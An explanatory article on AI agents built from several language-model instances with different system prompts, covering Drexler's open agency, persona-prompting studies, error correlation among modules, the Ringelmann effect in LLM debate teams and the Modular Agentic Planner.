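# Agents built from several language-model instances with different system prompts

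## The proposal and where it came from

A large language model is a neural network that reads a text and produces a probable continuation, one short piece (a token) at a time. A developer can run several copies of one model, give each copy different instructions, and write a small program that passes text between them. If all the copies serve a single goal, they make up one agent, a system that takes a series of actions to achieve something. Since about 2023, several writers have proposed that a general AI, able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, could be built this way, with one part thinking up possibilities, another deciding, and usually something in between discarding the bad ones. Some expect the first general AI to take this form, some expect the division to make agents more capable, and others favor it mainly for safety.

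### A small example

Suppose a web server's disk is nearly full, and someone asks an agent to free some space without taking the site down. One copy of the model, instructed to list possible remedies, returns four: delete the old log files, compress the images, move the database backups elsewhere, or remove unused software. A second copy, instructed to predict the result of a remedy, reads one of them and a description of the server. It predicts that deleting the logs would free forty gigabytes but also destroy records that the accounts department needs until December. A third copy, instructed to choose one remedy, reads all four with their forecasts and chooses to move the backups.

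Each running copy is an *instance*. It has its own *context*, which is all the text it can read when it produces its next output, and the *system prompt* is the standing instruction at the head of that context. The instances may share the same *weights*, the numbers that training has fixed inside the network, and in that case they differ only in what they read. An instance with one function inside a larger agent is a *module*. The ordinary program around the modules is the *scaffold*. Here it could be thirty lines long: it calls the first module, cuts the answer into four pieces, calls the second module once for each piece, pastes everything into the context of the third, runs the command that matches the choice, saves the outcome in a file, and starts again if the disk is still full. One round takes six calls to the model. (Strictly, the forecasts come from four instances with the same system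 prompt, since each call begins with a fresh context.)

The module that picks a remedy is a *decision module*, as is a module that determines which other module runs next. Proposing and forecasting are both jobs for an *imagination module*, because both deal with things that have not happened. The forecaster is also a *world model*, which is anything that predicts the next state of an environment from its present state and an action. A cautious designer might add a module that removes any remedy touching customer data before the other modules see it. Such a module is a *filter*, which papers also call a monitor, critic, judge or verifier. Together, the modules form a *modular agent*. A *single-instance agent* does all its reasoning in one context, with or without tools. It could also handle the full disk, by writing out the options, the forecasts and the choice one after another.

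*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) likens language models to production systems, an old kind of AI program that rewrites strings of symbols. Its notation makes it easier to see why a few lines of English can turn one model into three different parts. If X is the prompt and Y is a continuation, a call to the model is X ⇝ X Y. The model assigns a probability to every possible continuation Y₁, Y₂ and so on, and the call draws one of them. The weights determine those probabilities for any given X, while the scaffold controls X and which of the Ys goes into the next X.

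Such agents are now common. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a documentation page for its programming tool Claude Code, describes helpers that each have their own context, system prompt, tools and permissions, and that return only a summary. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* explains that a user defines a helper in a text file and can give it a different model. The main reason given for using helpers is to keep the main conversation free of text that nobody will look at again, such as the results of a search through log files. People writing about the idea in 2023 hoped it would achieve more than this.

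### Two neighbouring ideas

Division by prompt differs from the division in a *mixture-of-experts* network, though the two are easy to confuse. As *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) describes, designers build separate "experts" into such a network to carry out different computations. Some division also emerges without being designed. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) traced which neurons language models use on 46 tasks involving language and formal, social and physical reasoning. The models used overlapping neurons for tasks that draw on the same network in a human brain, and distinct neurons for tasks that draw on different brain networks. Every instance in a modular agent contains all of these groups of neurons, which no system prompt created and between which no scaffold carries text.

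A group of agents with separate goals resembles the server agent more closely. In a Stanford experiment, ChatGPT ran 25 characters in a simulated town. Each character had a paragraph describing who it was, such as a pharmacy shopkeeper, and whom it knew. The characters organised a Valentine's Day celebration. Like the server agent, the experiment used one model with different prompts, though on a larger scale. But the shopkeeper has its own goals, while the three modules on the server have none apart from the disk.

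The line between one agent and a population is not always clear. In the discussion of *AGIs as collectives*, one reader brought up a training scheme in which a single network learns to imitate a person who can consult many copies of an earlier network. The scheme produces one network, but if the imitation were perfect, its answers would match those of an enormous hierarchy of people. The reader saw no clear answer to which of the two it would be.

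### Minds made of parts

In the 1980s Marvin Minsky coined the phrase "society of mind" for the idea that intelligence comes from many simple modules that cooperate to reach goals none of them could reach alone.

*Cognitive Cells* (2026) traces today's language agents back to Minsky and to the cognitive architectures Soar and ACT-R, programs that model a whole mind as a set of interacting functions. In *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind*, Zhuge, Liu and colleagues (2023) recall neural-network versions from the 1980s and 1990s that already combined a decision module with a world model. One network chose actions, while a second learned to predict their consequences. The first could then try out sequences of actions in simulation and execute the one with the highest predicted reward.

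Those networks exchanged numbers through fixed connections. Language models exchange ordinary text, so a designer can add or replace one without changing how the rest communicate. Zhuge and colleagues used this freedom to build a large system for improving requests to an image generator. It had 26 "artists", each made of three copies of the same ChatGPT model. A questioner interviewed an answerer that had instructions to be, say, a Cubist, and a leader wrote up the result. Fifty critics with assigned professions, such as lawyer, voted on the 26 proposals, and a collector counted the votes. The experimenters judged from a few examples that the winning prompts tended to give more artistic pictures. This shows that agents can be connected in this way, but it hardly measures how much the arrangement helps.

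### Roles, with a person choosing

In February 2023 Eric Drexler, then at Oxford, proposed the "open agency" in *The Open Agency Model*. He objected to the habit in AI safety research of picturing advanced AI as one agent that makes its plans in private and then carries them out itself. In an open agency, generative models receive a goal as a prompt and produce many different plans, which independent critics help to compare. Other agents, each with a bounded task, a schedule and a budget, carry out the chosen plan in small steps, and further evaluators check the results so that people can revise the plan. Drexler started from how people already use generative models, asking several times, varying the prompt and discarding most of the outputs. He thought a unitary agent may do well at tasks that call for fast decisions, such as driving and board games. But he saw no gain in combining planning,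 management, execution and audit in one opaque process for long tasks that take many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug.

His sequel of 30 March 2023, *Role Architectures*, applies this at the level of prompts. Drexler argues that even if one intelligent model can do everything, dividing its work into roles is worthwhile because it makes the system more transparent and takes little extra effort, since the model can fill every role and even help to design them. Similar roles may need "no more than different prompts". For less similar roles, a developer can train the model a little more and spread the cost over many instances. Wrapper software, or a scaffold, sets a proposer against a critic or repeats a step. Each role works in episodes, in which an instance receives its inputs, does one limited job and stops. An episode can be short even if the job is to write a ten-year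 plan. The next episode starts with no memory of earlier ones unless the designers have added a store of records, which they should keep readable.

Machine-learning researchers have reason to distrust this kind of structure, because simple general methods have repeatedly beaten elaborate ones, a pattern they call the bitter lesson. Drexler answers that the lesson concerns the design of networks and has little bearing on how people apply them. A universal model, he writes, would not imply a universal prompt. His argument seems correct, but it only answers an objection and gives no reason to think that a workflow of six prompts will beat one long prompt on a given task.

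In Drexler's design, "choice is a human function", while AI evaluates and explains. His central claim is that this design is safer, because plans are written as text that others can inspect and the failure of one part does limited damage. He also calls such systems effective, but he does not argue that roles make a model smarter.

Readers questioned Drexler about how much hardware the scheme would need. One defender estimated ten to twenty times as much. A critic doubted that well-behaved parts would make a well-behaved whole, since each part might gain from a larger budget. The critic had first thought Drexler meant that people would rule on every decision. The defender replied that the arrows in Drexler's diagram let evaluation bypass humans, which was necessary because no person could check terabytes of machine instructions. On that reading, the design already leaves much of the decision-making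 to other models.

### Which kind of AI comes first

Other proposals from the same spring were forecasts. Programmers had just released AutoGPT and BabyAGI, scripts that call a language model in a loop until it has worked through a goal. In April 2023 the term *language model cognitive architecture* came into use for such systems, on the view that they are rough models of a brain with a language model at the centre. On this view, a language model alone is superb at automatic language but does not pursue goals on its own and has no senses. It also lacks episodic memory, the recall of particular past events, and executive function, psychologists' term for the ways a brain directs its own processing, such as holding on to a goal, checking progress and noticing that it is stuck.

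With a bare chatbot, the user supplies the executive function. The user has the goal, writes the prompt, judges the answer and tries again if it is poor. AutoGPT assigns those jobs to the model. It uses a scripted prompt to get the model to split the goal into subgoals, each of which leads to an action such as a web search. It then calls the model again to check whether the subgoal is complete, and either repeats the step or moves on. For memory, AutoGPT stores text from earlier steps, searches it for passages that resemble the current situation, and adds them back into the context.

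Proponents expected these additions to strengthen each other. For example, an agent that failed to order a hairbrush from a website could identify which part of the task was hard, then use the answer to look up earlier orders that ran into the same problem. Agents at the time strayed from their tasks and got stuck in loops, but proponents thought agents with these additions might well become the standard route to general AI and be more capable than the model inside them. They acknowledged that larger models might overtake the approach.

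The Identity-Context-Action design, sketched in about 2022 and made public in 2023, splits what a model reads and does into an Identity (goals and taboos), a Context (the state of the world around the agent) and Actions, which small submodules carry out by typing, clicking or shifting attention. One suggested submodule filters out useless observations before they reach the context, which at the time held about 2,000 tokens. The sketch gave a probability above 90 percent that the first weak general AI would have this architecture. But the design rules out very little. Nearly every language agent in use has a system prompt, a record of recent events and a set of tools, even when one instance does all the reasoning, so the forecast could come true without supporting the case for separate modules.

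A third argument came from software engineering. Large programs consist of parts that programmers build and test separately. In 2023, ChatGPT still made illegal chess moves, so anyone who wanted it to play well did better to pass the moves to Stockfish, a dedicated chess program. General AI might therefore first appear as something like a company, in which a manager system assigns work to specialists with different weights and different training. This argument concerns which systems will be more capable in the near term, and therefore which will come first. Its proponents admit that a rigid division may prevent skills from carrying over between fields.

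Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, give a newer version, which they call patchwork AGI. In their example, one agent finds the company filings for a financial report, another extracts the figures, another runs the trend analysis, and an orchestrator assembles the result, which none of them could have produced alone. Much of their argument is about cost. They say a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so customers will settle for cheaper specialists. They present this as a plausible path to AGI that safety research has neglected, and worry most about general ability emerging from a network that nobody designed as one system. They worry less about an agent that developers divide on purpose, since the developers could build in safeguards.

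*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, however, argues that specialised models have mostly failed to appear. It holds that frontier language models do best at virtually every task that AI does well, and that a developer gains more by putting as much computing power as possible into one model and its data than by training many. A commenter in *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected* makes a similar point against Drexler's older picture of AI as a collection of separate services. The reply in the same thread is that a future GPT could still act as millions of coordinating copies. These views can both be right, because a single model can fill many roles. Its success weakens the case for training a company of specialists without weakening the case for dividing work among instances. Prompts cost so little that the economics of training hardly affect their use.

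### What the parts might add

Cameron Buckner, a philosopher at the University of Florida, makes the most developed case that a language model can do more as part of a larger system than on its own. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner (2025) compares the model's role to inner speech, the silent talk people use to remind themselves of a goal or a sequence of steps. He argues that a language model alone has no stable memory, goals or imagination. It could coordinate modules that have these, because its output is text that the other modules can take in and because it works serially, one token after another. The modules he describes are often different networks. In Google's Inner Monologue robot, a vision system describes the scene and a detector reports whether the last action succeeded. Both add sentences to the prompt of a language model that plans the next move. When a block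 was too heavy to lift and this information was in the prompt, the planner proposed finding a lighter one.

He also describes Tree of Thoughts, which needs only a language model and a search program. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The model proposes partial calculations, an evaluation step marks the ones that cannot lead to 24, and the program pursues the rest. Keeping five candidates at a time, the system solved 74 percent of the games, compared with 7.3 percent for GPT-4 on its own.

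That is a large gap, but the tree also uses many more calls. Two other findings that Buckner reports make it hard to attribute the gap to the division into modules. Kojima and colleagues raised a GPT-3 model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7 to 78.7 percent just by adding a request to reason in steps, with one instance and no modules. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman found that models could learn to solve two artificial tasks almost perfectly when allowed to first produce a row of meaningless dots, and failed without the dots, so extra computation can help even when the text is empty. A fair test of a modular agent therefore needs a *matched budget*, under which each design may use the same amount of computation, usually counted in tokens.

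In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) instead base the capability claim on the study of human groups. They argue from research on organisations and science that large and diverse groups make most intellectual progress, and they expect the same of AI. The argument depends on differences between the group's members, and copies of one model with different prompts may not differ enough.

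### What the proposals leave open

The most basic unsettled choice is what makes two modules distinct. They can differ in a few sentences of the system prompt, the text selected for their context, their tools, or their weights, and the proposals switch between these definitions. Drexler says explicitly that his roles do not determine which systems fill them.

The proposals also differ on which part makes the decision. Zhuge and colleagues tested two ways of organising the models on multiple-choice questions about pictures. In the "monarchy", one copy of a language model questioned three vision models and summarised their replies, and a second copy read the summary and chose an answer. This scored 67.4 percent, compared with 60.3 percent for the best single model in their comparison. The score was lower when the vision models could vote, perhaps because they understood language poorly.

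These systems also differ in how their modules share information. The Inner Monologue robot puts every report into one running prompt. Claude Code's subagents return only a summary, which saves context space but loses whatever the summary leaves out. Buckner leaves open whether the other modules would understand text broadcast to all of them well enough to use it.

Someone or something also has to choose which answers to keep. Users used to do this themselves, reading five answers and keeping one, and Drexler would leave the final choice to them. AutoGPT gives the judging to another call of the same model, which may have the same blind spots as the call that wrote the answer.

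## What a different system prompt separates, and what it does not

A scaffold can separate modules that share weights by their permissions, contexts and instructions, but some of these separations are firmer than others. The scaffold's code enforces permissions. If the scaffold on the server with the full disk runs only the chooser's commands, the proposer cannot delete a file, whatever text it produces. Separate contexts are nearly as firm, since an instance cannot read text the scaffold has not given it. Instructions are much weaker. A model told to "List remedies but do not rank them" is less likely to rank them, but it may still do so.

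The instances share the same weights, so they have the same knowledge, habits and blind spots. Suppose the model has learned, wrongly, that a certain folder on such servers holds only temporary files. The proposer will probably suggest emptying it, the forecaster will predict no harm, and the chooser will see a harmless way to free space. Telling the chooser to be suspicious may help it notice a contradiction in the text, but won't inform it that the folder holds other files too.

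*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tested how much role prompts make copies of the same model differ in their errors. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat read the same claim and evidence, and each decided whether the evidence supported the claim. The "skeptic" looked for contradictions and gaps, the "advocate" accepted paraphrase and direct inference, and the "domain expert" checked names, quantities and coverage. Despite their different instructions, the advocate and the domain expert had an error correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean that they always failed together. The correlations for the two pairs that included the skeptic were 0.52 and 0.65.

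To test whether the prompts were just badly written, Ji ran an automatic procedure that examined the panel's failures and rewrote the role prompts. A new skeptic prompt raised accuracy on fresh items by 5.8 points, and by 5.0 points in a repeat, though the first gain was not statistically reliable given that Ji had tried seven alternatives. The panel got 49 of the 120 fresh items wrong under every version of the prompts. The weights may not explain all 49 errors, because the evidence and the voting rule also stayed fixed.

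### Job titles and accuracy

Developers often start a module's prompt with a profession, such as "You are an expert economist". *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested twelve such personas on six models. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering school and professional subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6 percent without a persona to 68.0 percent with a short one and 66.3 percent with a long one. In one example, a model correctly gave the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. With a mathematician's persona, it counted nine ways of rolling less than 3, when there is only one.

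The same technique worked well for changing a model's manner and making it more cautious. A "safety monitor" prompt raised the share of harmful requests that a model refused on one test from 53.2 to 70.9 percent, and here the longer prompt did better. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona strengthens what a model learned when its developers trained it to follow instructions, but makes it somewhat worse at recalling facts it had learned earlier. Their results fit this explanation, though they did not examine the models' internal workings to check it. By contrast, every persona improved the reasoning, coding and science answers of models trained on long worked solutions, regardless of the profession named, so the extra text seems to have helped these models more than the expertise did.

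In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in open-ended answers. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 questions with and without expert roles, and another model graded the answers out of five. With the best-matched roles, the average score for depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55 and accuracy from 4.05 to about 4.0. Overall scores rose slightly for answers to requests for advice and fell slightly for explanations. The answers with roles were also longer, and the grading model may have mistaken length for depth.

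According to *Principled Personas* (2025), expert personas often helped or made no difference, but irrelevant personal details, such as a name or a color, frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models.

These results are a reason to describe a module's job in its prompt and leave out the persona. They are weaker evidence about whether to divide the work among modules. A persona experiment keeps the question the same and changes only the introduction, whereas a critic module is given a different question, namely what is wrong with the plan. That question can elicit knowledge that the original one did not, even when calling the module an "expert critic" adds nothing.

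### Paying for a larger difference

A prompt is the cheapest of four ways to specialise a module.

| Method | What the developer pays for | What differs between modules |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions alone | Some extra tokens on every call | The task, tone and output format |
| Instructions with examples | More tokens on every call, and the work of choosing examples | The same, plus a pattern to imitate |
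| Fine-tuning, or further training for the role | Training data, a training run, and tests for lost skills | Some of the behaviour stored in the weights |
| A different model | A second model to host or rent, and prompts adapted to it | The weights, and to some extent the training data |

Examples are most useful when a standard is easier to show than to describe. A developer could give the disk agent's filter five remedies that an administrator rejected and the reasons for each rejection. *Role Architectures* also suggests including a sketch of the desired solution for the model to fill in.

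Fine-tuning can correct a tendency that interferes with a model's role. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system in which two modules debated a claim before a moderator. The untrained moderator tended to return neutral verdicts even when the evidence was decisive, and training it on synthetic debates corrected this. But ordinary fine-tuning can damage a model's other abilities, and good examples of expert work to train on are hard to collect.

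Hu and colleagues tried to avoid both problems. Their model wrote its own practice questions, answered each with and without a persona, and compared the two answers. They kept the cases in which the persona had helped and used them to train an adapter, a small set of weights added alongside the original ones. A gate switches the adapter on only for requests that should benefit. The resulting model kept its original accuracy on multiple-choice questions and improved in safety and the quality of its written answers. Such a module still shares nearly all its knowledge with the other modules.

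Using a different model changes more than using a different system prompt, but the effect depends on which role the model fills. Pavlíček and colleagues built a fact-checking procedure in which two modules propose quotations for or against a claim and an auditor decides what each quotation establishes. Ordinary code then derives a verdict or abstains. They ran it on 300 claims, with the same evidence each time, and varied which model filled each role. Changing the auditor's model changed the outcome, while changing the proposers' models had little effect. Yet neither a larger auditor nor one from another model family made the verdicts more reliable, and between 77 and 81 percent were correct in every arrangement.

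In a small pilot on tasks that require tools, the team improved when the stronger of two models checked the weaker one's plans, and got worse when the two swapped roles. Having one model fill three roles brought no improvement. A developer who can afford a stronger model for only one role should therefore probably try it as the checker first, but should measure the result, since a larger model may also behave in unwanted ways. In the fact-checking study, a single 27-billion-parameter judge was right on 156 claims, while a 9-billion-parameter judge from the same family was right on 186, mainly because the larger one declined to decide far more often.

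### Counting independent opinions

Having several modules check an answer works best when they make different mistakes. Statisticians express the overlap as the correlation, ρ, between the modules' errors. At ρ = 0, one module's error gives no information about whether another is wrong too, and at ρ = 1 they get exactly the same questions wrong. Shared weights raise ρ, and so do hard questions, which unrelated models also get wrong.

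Suppose each of n modules is right with probability p. Counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, a single vote has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent votes has variance p(1 − p)/n. If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The effective number of opinions is the number of independent votes that would give the same variance:

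n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ten modules at ρ = 0.5, this is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. A hundred modules would give 1.98, and adding more would never bring the total to 2, because the limit is 1/ρ. Ji's three roles, with an average correlation of about 0.68, are equivalent to about 1.3 independent opinions. The formula measures how much averaging reduces noise. If the model is usually wrong about something, adding votes only produces the wrong answer more consistently.

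Models from different companies can still make correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average error correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, and at 0.2, three people would be equivalent to 2.1 independent forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models agree more often in their mistakes if they share a developer or base architecture, or if both are accurate. The last finding suggests that errors may become less independent as models improve.

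How closely models' scores correlate also depends on the task. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), the scores of Claude, GPT and Gemini correlated at 0.38 to 0.50 on a route-planning problem but negatively on a molecule-design task, where one model tended to do well when another did badly.

Different prompts can sometimes produce this kind of variety within one model. *DIANOIA* (2026) gave three copies the roles of Minimalist, Skeptic and Explorer on 500 short programming problems. Their successes had an average correlation of −0.15, which would make three copies equivalent to 4.3 independent ones. This result needs replication, because copies of a model usually all fail on the same hard problems, which pushes the correlation above zero. *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025) had one model answer several interpretations of a yes/no question. A majority vote over those answers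 often did better than a vote among different models.

Variety can also reduce accuracy. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026), a more sharply distinguished set of personas had less correlated errors than another set (0.39 versus 0.46). But its members were individually less accurate, and the two sets' majority votes were almost equally accurate, at 75.3 and 76.0 percent.

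### The Ringelmann effect

In 1913 Maximilien Ringelmann published measurements of people pulling on a rope, in which the pull per person fell as the team grew. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, look for a similar decline in teams of language models. They let the correlation depend on the team's size N, as ρ = cN^(−β), and put this into the formula above:

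R(N) = N_eff / N = 1 / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

R is the fraction of the team that adds something new. The number c sets the general level of correlation, and β describes how fast that correlation falls as members join. If β is 0, the effective number cannot exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective number keeps growing but ever more slowly, roughly as N^β/c. If β is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to the team's size.

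The main experiments used up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and repeat runs used two other small models. Each copy answered a question alone and then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition, it read the other copies' answers before revising. In one control it read only its own earlier answer, and in another it read answers to unrelated questions. The tests were MMLU-Hard and GPQA, which are multiple choice, and GSM-Hard, which consists of arithmetic problems with numerical answers.

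Bertalanič and Fortuna count a team's effective members as 2^H, where H is the entropy of the team's answers, a measure of their spread in bits. Ten identical answers give 1, and an even split between two answers gives 2. Different answers raise the count whether or not they are right.

For a new model or task, the paper recommends a pilot with teams of 2, 3 and 5 on at least 200 questions. The developer averages 2^H over the questions at each team size, divides by N to get R, and fits c and β by least squares, with β held between 0 and 1. The developer can then use the fitted curve to predict results for larger teams. For Qwen, predictions for teams of 7 to 30 were off by 5.5 percent on average, compared with 8.3 percent for the simpler formula with β fixed at 0.

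The paper's worked example is inconsistent, however. It lists pilot values of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.65 for R and derives c = 0.57 and β = 0.014, but those parameters give 0.64, 0.47 and 0.31. Anyone using the recipe should first reproduce the published fit. The very close fits reported for all 44 combinations of model, task and condition are also weaker evidence than they look, because when a team is equivalent to about one member at every size, R is close to 1/N, and almost any formula with a ceiling will fit that.

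The direct measurements do not depend on the fit. After debate, 30 copies of Qwen were worth 1.12 members on MMLU-Hard, 1.15 on GPQA and 1.79 on GSM-Hard. On MMLU-Hard, the copies' agreement was already 0.97 before they had read anything from each other, so debate was not the only cause of the low variety. On GSM-Hard, copies that reread only their own answers were worth 6.1 members, but much of that variety was different wrong numbers. When answers were counted only as right or wrong, the estimated ceiling on GSM-Hard was about 1.4 members. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights had even less variety after debate on GSM-Hard, at 1.24 members.

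Of the changes they tried, mixing models made the most consistent difference. Teams made up equally of Qwen, Llama and Ministral raised the estimated ceiling from 1.18 to 1.86 on MMLU-Hard, from 1.74 to 2.85 on GSM-Hard and from 1.24 to 1.80 on GPQA. The gains they observed with 30 members were smaller: from 1.12 to 1.34, 1.79 to 2.25 and 1.15 to 1.27. More variety did not always mean more right answers, either. The mixed team scored 32.0 percent on GSM-Hard, compared with 26.4 for Qwen alone, but only 44.5 percent on MMLU-Hard, compared with 57.9. (The mixed teams answered a subset of 200 questions from each test, so the scores are not strictly comparable.)

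Sparser links between copies helped slightly. When each copy read one other answer per round instead of nine, β (calculated from how often pairs agreed) rose from 0.09 to 0.17 on GSM-Hard and from 0.03 to 0.06 on MMLU-Hard. Agreement depended more on the total number of answers each copy read than on how they were spread across rounds. Reading two peers for three rounds produced about as much agreement as reading one peer for six.

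Filtering out the least confident quarter of the votes did not raise the ceiling. The experiments did not include different roles or a separate verifier, though the paper predicts that a verifier would help if it were independent of the team but not if it were the same model. The measurements apply most directly to modules of an agent that answer the same question, such as a panel of critics, and less to a proposer and a forecaster, which do different work.

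### When a separate context is enough

A reviewer can benefit from not having read the author's reasoning, even when both have identical weights. Pavlíček and colleagues cite evidence that an earlier score in a judge's context shifts the judge's own score towards it, and that telling the judge to ignore the earlier score does not remove the effect. They therefore hide from their auditor which proposer offered a quotation and whether it was offered for or against the claim. A judge with a separate context may still favor text that its own model wrote.

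In Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates on MMLU-Hard, which used teams of ten, copies with the right answer gave it up 60 percent of the time when the majority was wrong. Copies with the wrong answer corrected it 89 percent of the time when the majority was right. Reading other copies' answers was therefore often useful, but it also removed disagreement that might have warned a user. On GPQA, all 30 copies ended with the same wrong answer on 48 percent of the questions after debate, compared with 35 percent when they reread only their own work.

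A worker also benefits from a context without irrelevant material. *Who's Asking?* (2025) added descriptions of the person asking to factual questions. Descriptions unrelated to the topic usually lowered accuracy. In the worst case, a model lost 55 percent of its original score on a set of biomedical questions. Descriptions that matched the topic tended to raise accuracy on the same set. This supports giving a worker the text relevant to its job rather than as little text as possible.

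Withholding too much information also does harm. On one of Ji's tests, panel members reached 83.6 percent accuracy when they could read the full history of the previous round and 78.8 percent when Ji hid it. The fact-checking auditor is a reasonable compromise because it reads the claim, all the evidence and every candidate quotation, and lacks only the proposers' conclusions about them.

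## The decision module

The decision module in the server agent made only one choice, picking from four remedies after reading their forecasts. Longer tasks involve many such choices, and the agent also has to decide what to work on next, whether to ask for other options, and when to stop. *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) describes the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP), which divides this work among six instances of GPT-4, each with its own prompt.

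MAP was designed to address a weakness in the language models of the time. When asked for a route through a building, the models often led the traveller between rooms that had no connecting door, even though they could correctly say there was no door when asked about those two rooms separately. They could spot the missing door but did not reliably do so while planning, so MAP's scaffold prompts a model with the separate question every time.

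### Six modules

| Module | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| TaskDecomposer | The current state and the final goal | A subgoal on the way to the goal |
| Actor | The current state, the subgoal, and any feedback from the Monitor | Two possible actions |
| Monitor | The current state and a proposed action | "Valid" or "invalid", with an explanation |
| Predictor | The current state and a proposed action | The state that would follow |
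| Evaluator | A predicted state and the subgoal | An estimate of the number of steps still needed |
| Orchestrator | A state and the subgoal | Yes or no: does the state match the subgoal? |

Each prompt gives the rules of the task, the module's job and, in most of the experiments, two or three worked examples. Once the agent reaches the subgoal, the final goal replaces it.

"Orchestrator" is a misleading name, since this module only compares a state with a goal to determine whether the work is finished. Ordinary code determines which module runs next. The code also chooses the action with the best estimate from the Evaluator, after excluding any that the Monitor vetoes. Decision-making is therefore spread across the three modules and the code.

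### One move in the Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time, may take only the top disk of a stack, and may never put a disk on a smaller one. The goal is to move the whole stack to the third peg. Mondal and colleagues replaced the disks with numbers and the pegs with lists, so that GPT-4 could not simply recall descriptions of the puzzle from its training data.

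MAP uses three procedures, one inside another. The innermost procedure produces two legal moves. The Actor proposes them and the Monitor checks each against the rules. If a move breaks a rule, the scaffold sends the Monitor's explanation back to the Actor, which tries again. (If the Actor gives the same move twice, the scaffold makes its output more random until the moves differ.)

The search procedure looks ahead from those two moves. The Predictor writes out the position after each one, and the Actor and Monitor produce two further moves from each new position. This continues to a fixed depth, where the Evaluator estimates how far each final position is from the goal. The scaffold then selects the first move that leads to the best final position.

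The outermost procedure builds the plan. It gets a subgoal from the TaskDecomposer and runs the search for one move at a time until the Orchestrator confirms that the agent has reached the subgoal. Then it does the same for the final goal.

Suppose a small, a medium and a large disk are on peg A and must be moved to peg C. The TaskDecomposer's subgoal is to leave the large disk on A and stack the other two on B, which clears the way for the large one. Only the small disk can move at first, so the Actor proposes moving it to B or to C, and the Monitor accepts both moves. The Predictor describes the position after each move, and the Orchestrator finds that neither matches the subgoal.

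The search now goes one level deeper. If the small disk is on C, the Actor can propose moving the medium disk to B, leaving the subgoal one move away. If the small disk is on B, the Actor can propose moving the medium disk to C, leaving the subgoal three moves away. An accurate Evaluator gives a higher score to the position one move from the subgoal, so the scaffold adds "small disk to C" to the plan.

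With two branches and a depth of two, searching for this one move takes 25 calls, even if the Monitor rejects nothing. The Actor accounts for three of them, the Monitor, Predictor and Orchestrator for six each, and the Evaluator for four. After the move, one more call to the Orchestrator checks the new position. In general, a search with B branches and depth L takes

(1 + 3B)(1 + B + … + B^(L−1)) + B^L

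calls. Every position that the search expands needs one call to the Actor and three calls for each proposed move, and every final position needs an estimate. At a depth of three, the same search would take 57 calls.

In practice, MAP averaged 43 calls for a whole three-disk problem, partly because the scaffold stores and reuses the results of earlier searches. It solved 72 percent of the problems at this depth, compared with 55 percent at a depth of one. A depth of three took 66 calls per problem and solved 69 percent, so the extra depth brought no improvement.

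### Results with GPT-4

In the main three-disk experiment, MAP solved 74 percent of the problems. A single call to GPT-4 solved 11 percent without worked examples and 46 percent with two. On four-disk problems, which were harder than any of the examples in the prompts, MAP solved 24 percent and no other method solved more than 5 percent. MAP made no illegal moves on either set.

Mondal and colleagues also used two sets of problems from PlanBench, a standard test of planning. In Logistics, the planner moves goods between cities by truck and airplane. In Mystery Blocksworld, it rearranges stacks of blocks, but arbitrary words replace the names of the objects and actions, so common sense about blocks doesn't help. The strongest alternative on both was chain of thought, in which a single instance reasons in steps after reading examples of step-by-step reasoning. StrategyQA is a question-answering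 test with questions such as whether Aristotle owned a laptop.

| Test | GPT-4 with chain of thought | MAP with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mystery Blocksworld | 10.6% | 27.4% |
| Logistics | 17% | 24% |
| StrategyQA | 84.7% | 87.7% |

These scores come from reduced versions of MAP. Mondal and colleagues left out tree search on the PlanBench problems because it was too expensive, and for Mystery Blocksworld they also left out the TaskDecomposer. The gain on Mystery Blocksworld came mainly from proposing an action, checking it and tracking the result. It also depended heavily on the worked examples, since MAP without them solved only 8.2 percent of the problems, about the same as a single call to GPT-4 with examples (7.8 percent). The StrategyQA gain is small and was measured on only 100 questions.

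MAP scored lower than a single instance with examples on one navigation task, averaging 48 percent compared with 54 percent. In that task, the experimenters changed the rewards in two rooms after the model had solved an earlier version. The methods also used different amounts of computation, since MAP made dozens of calls for a Hanoi problem that the single-instance methods answered in one.

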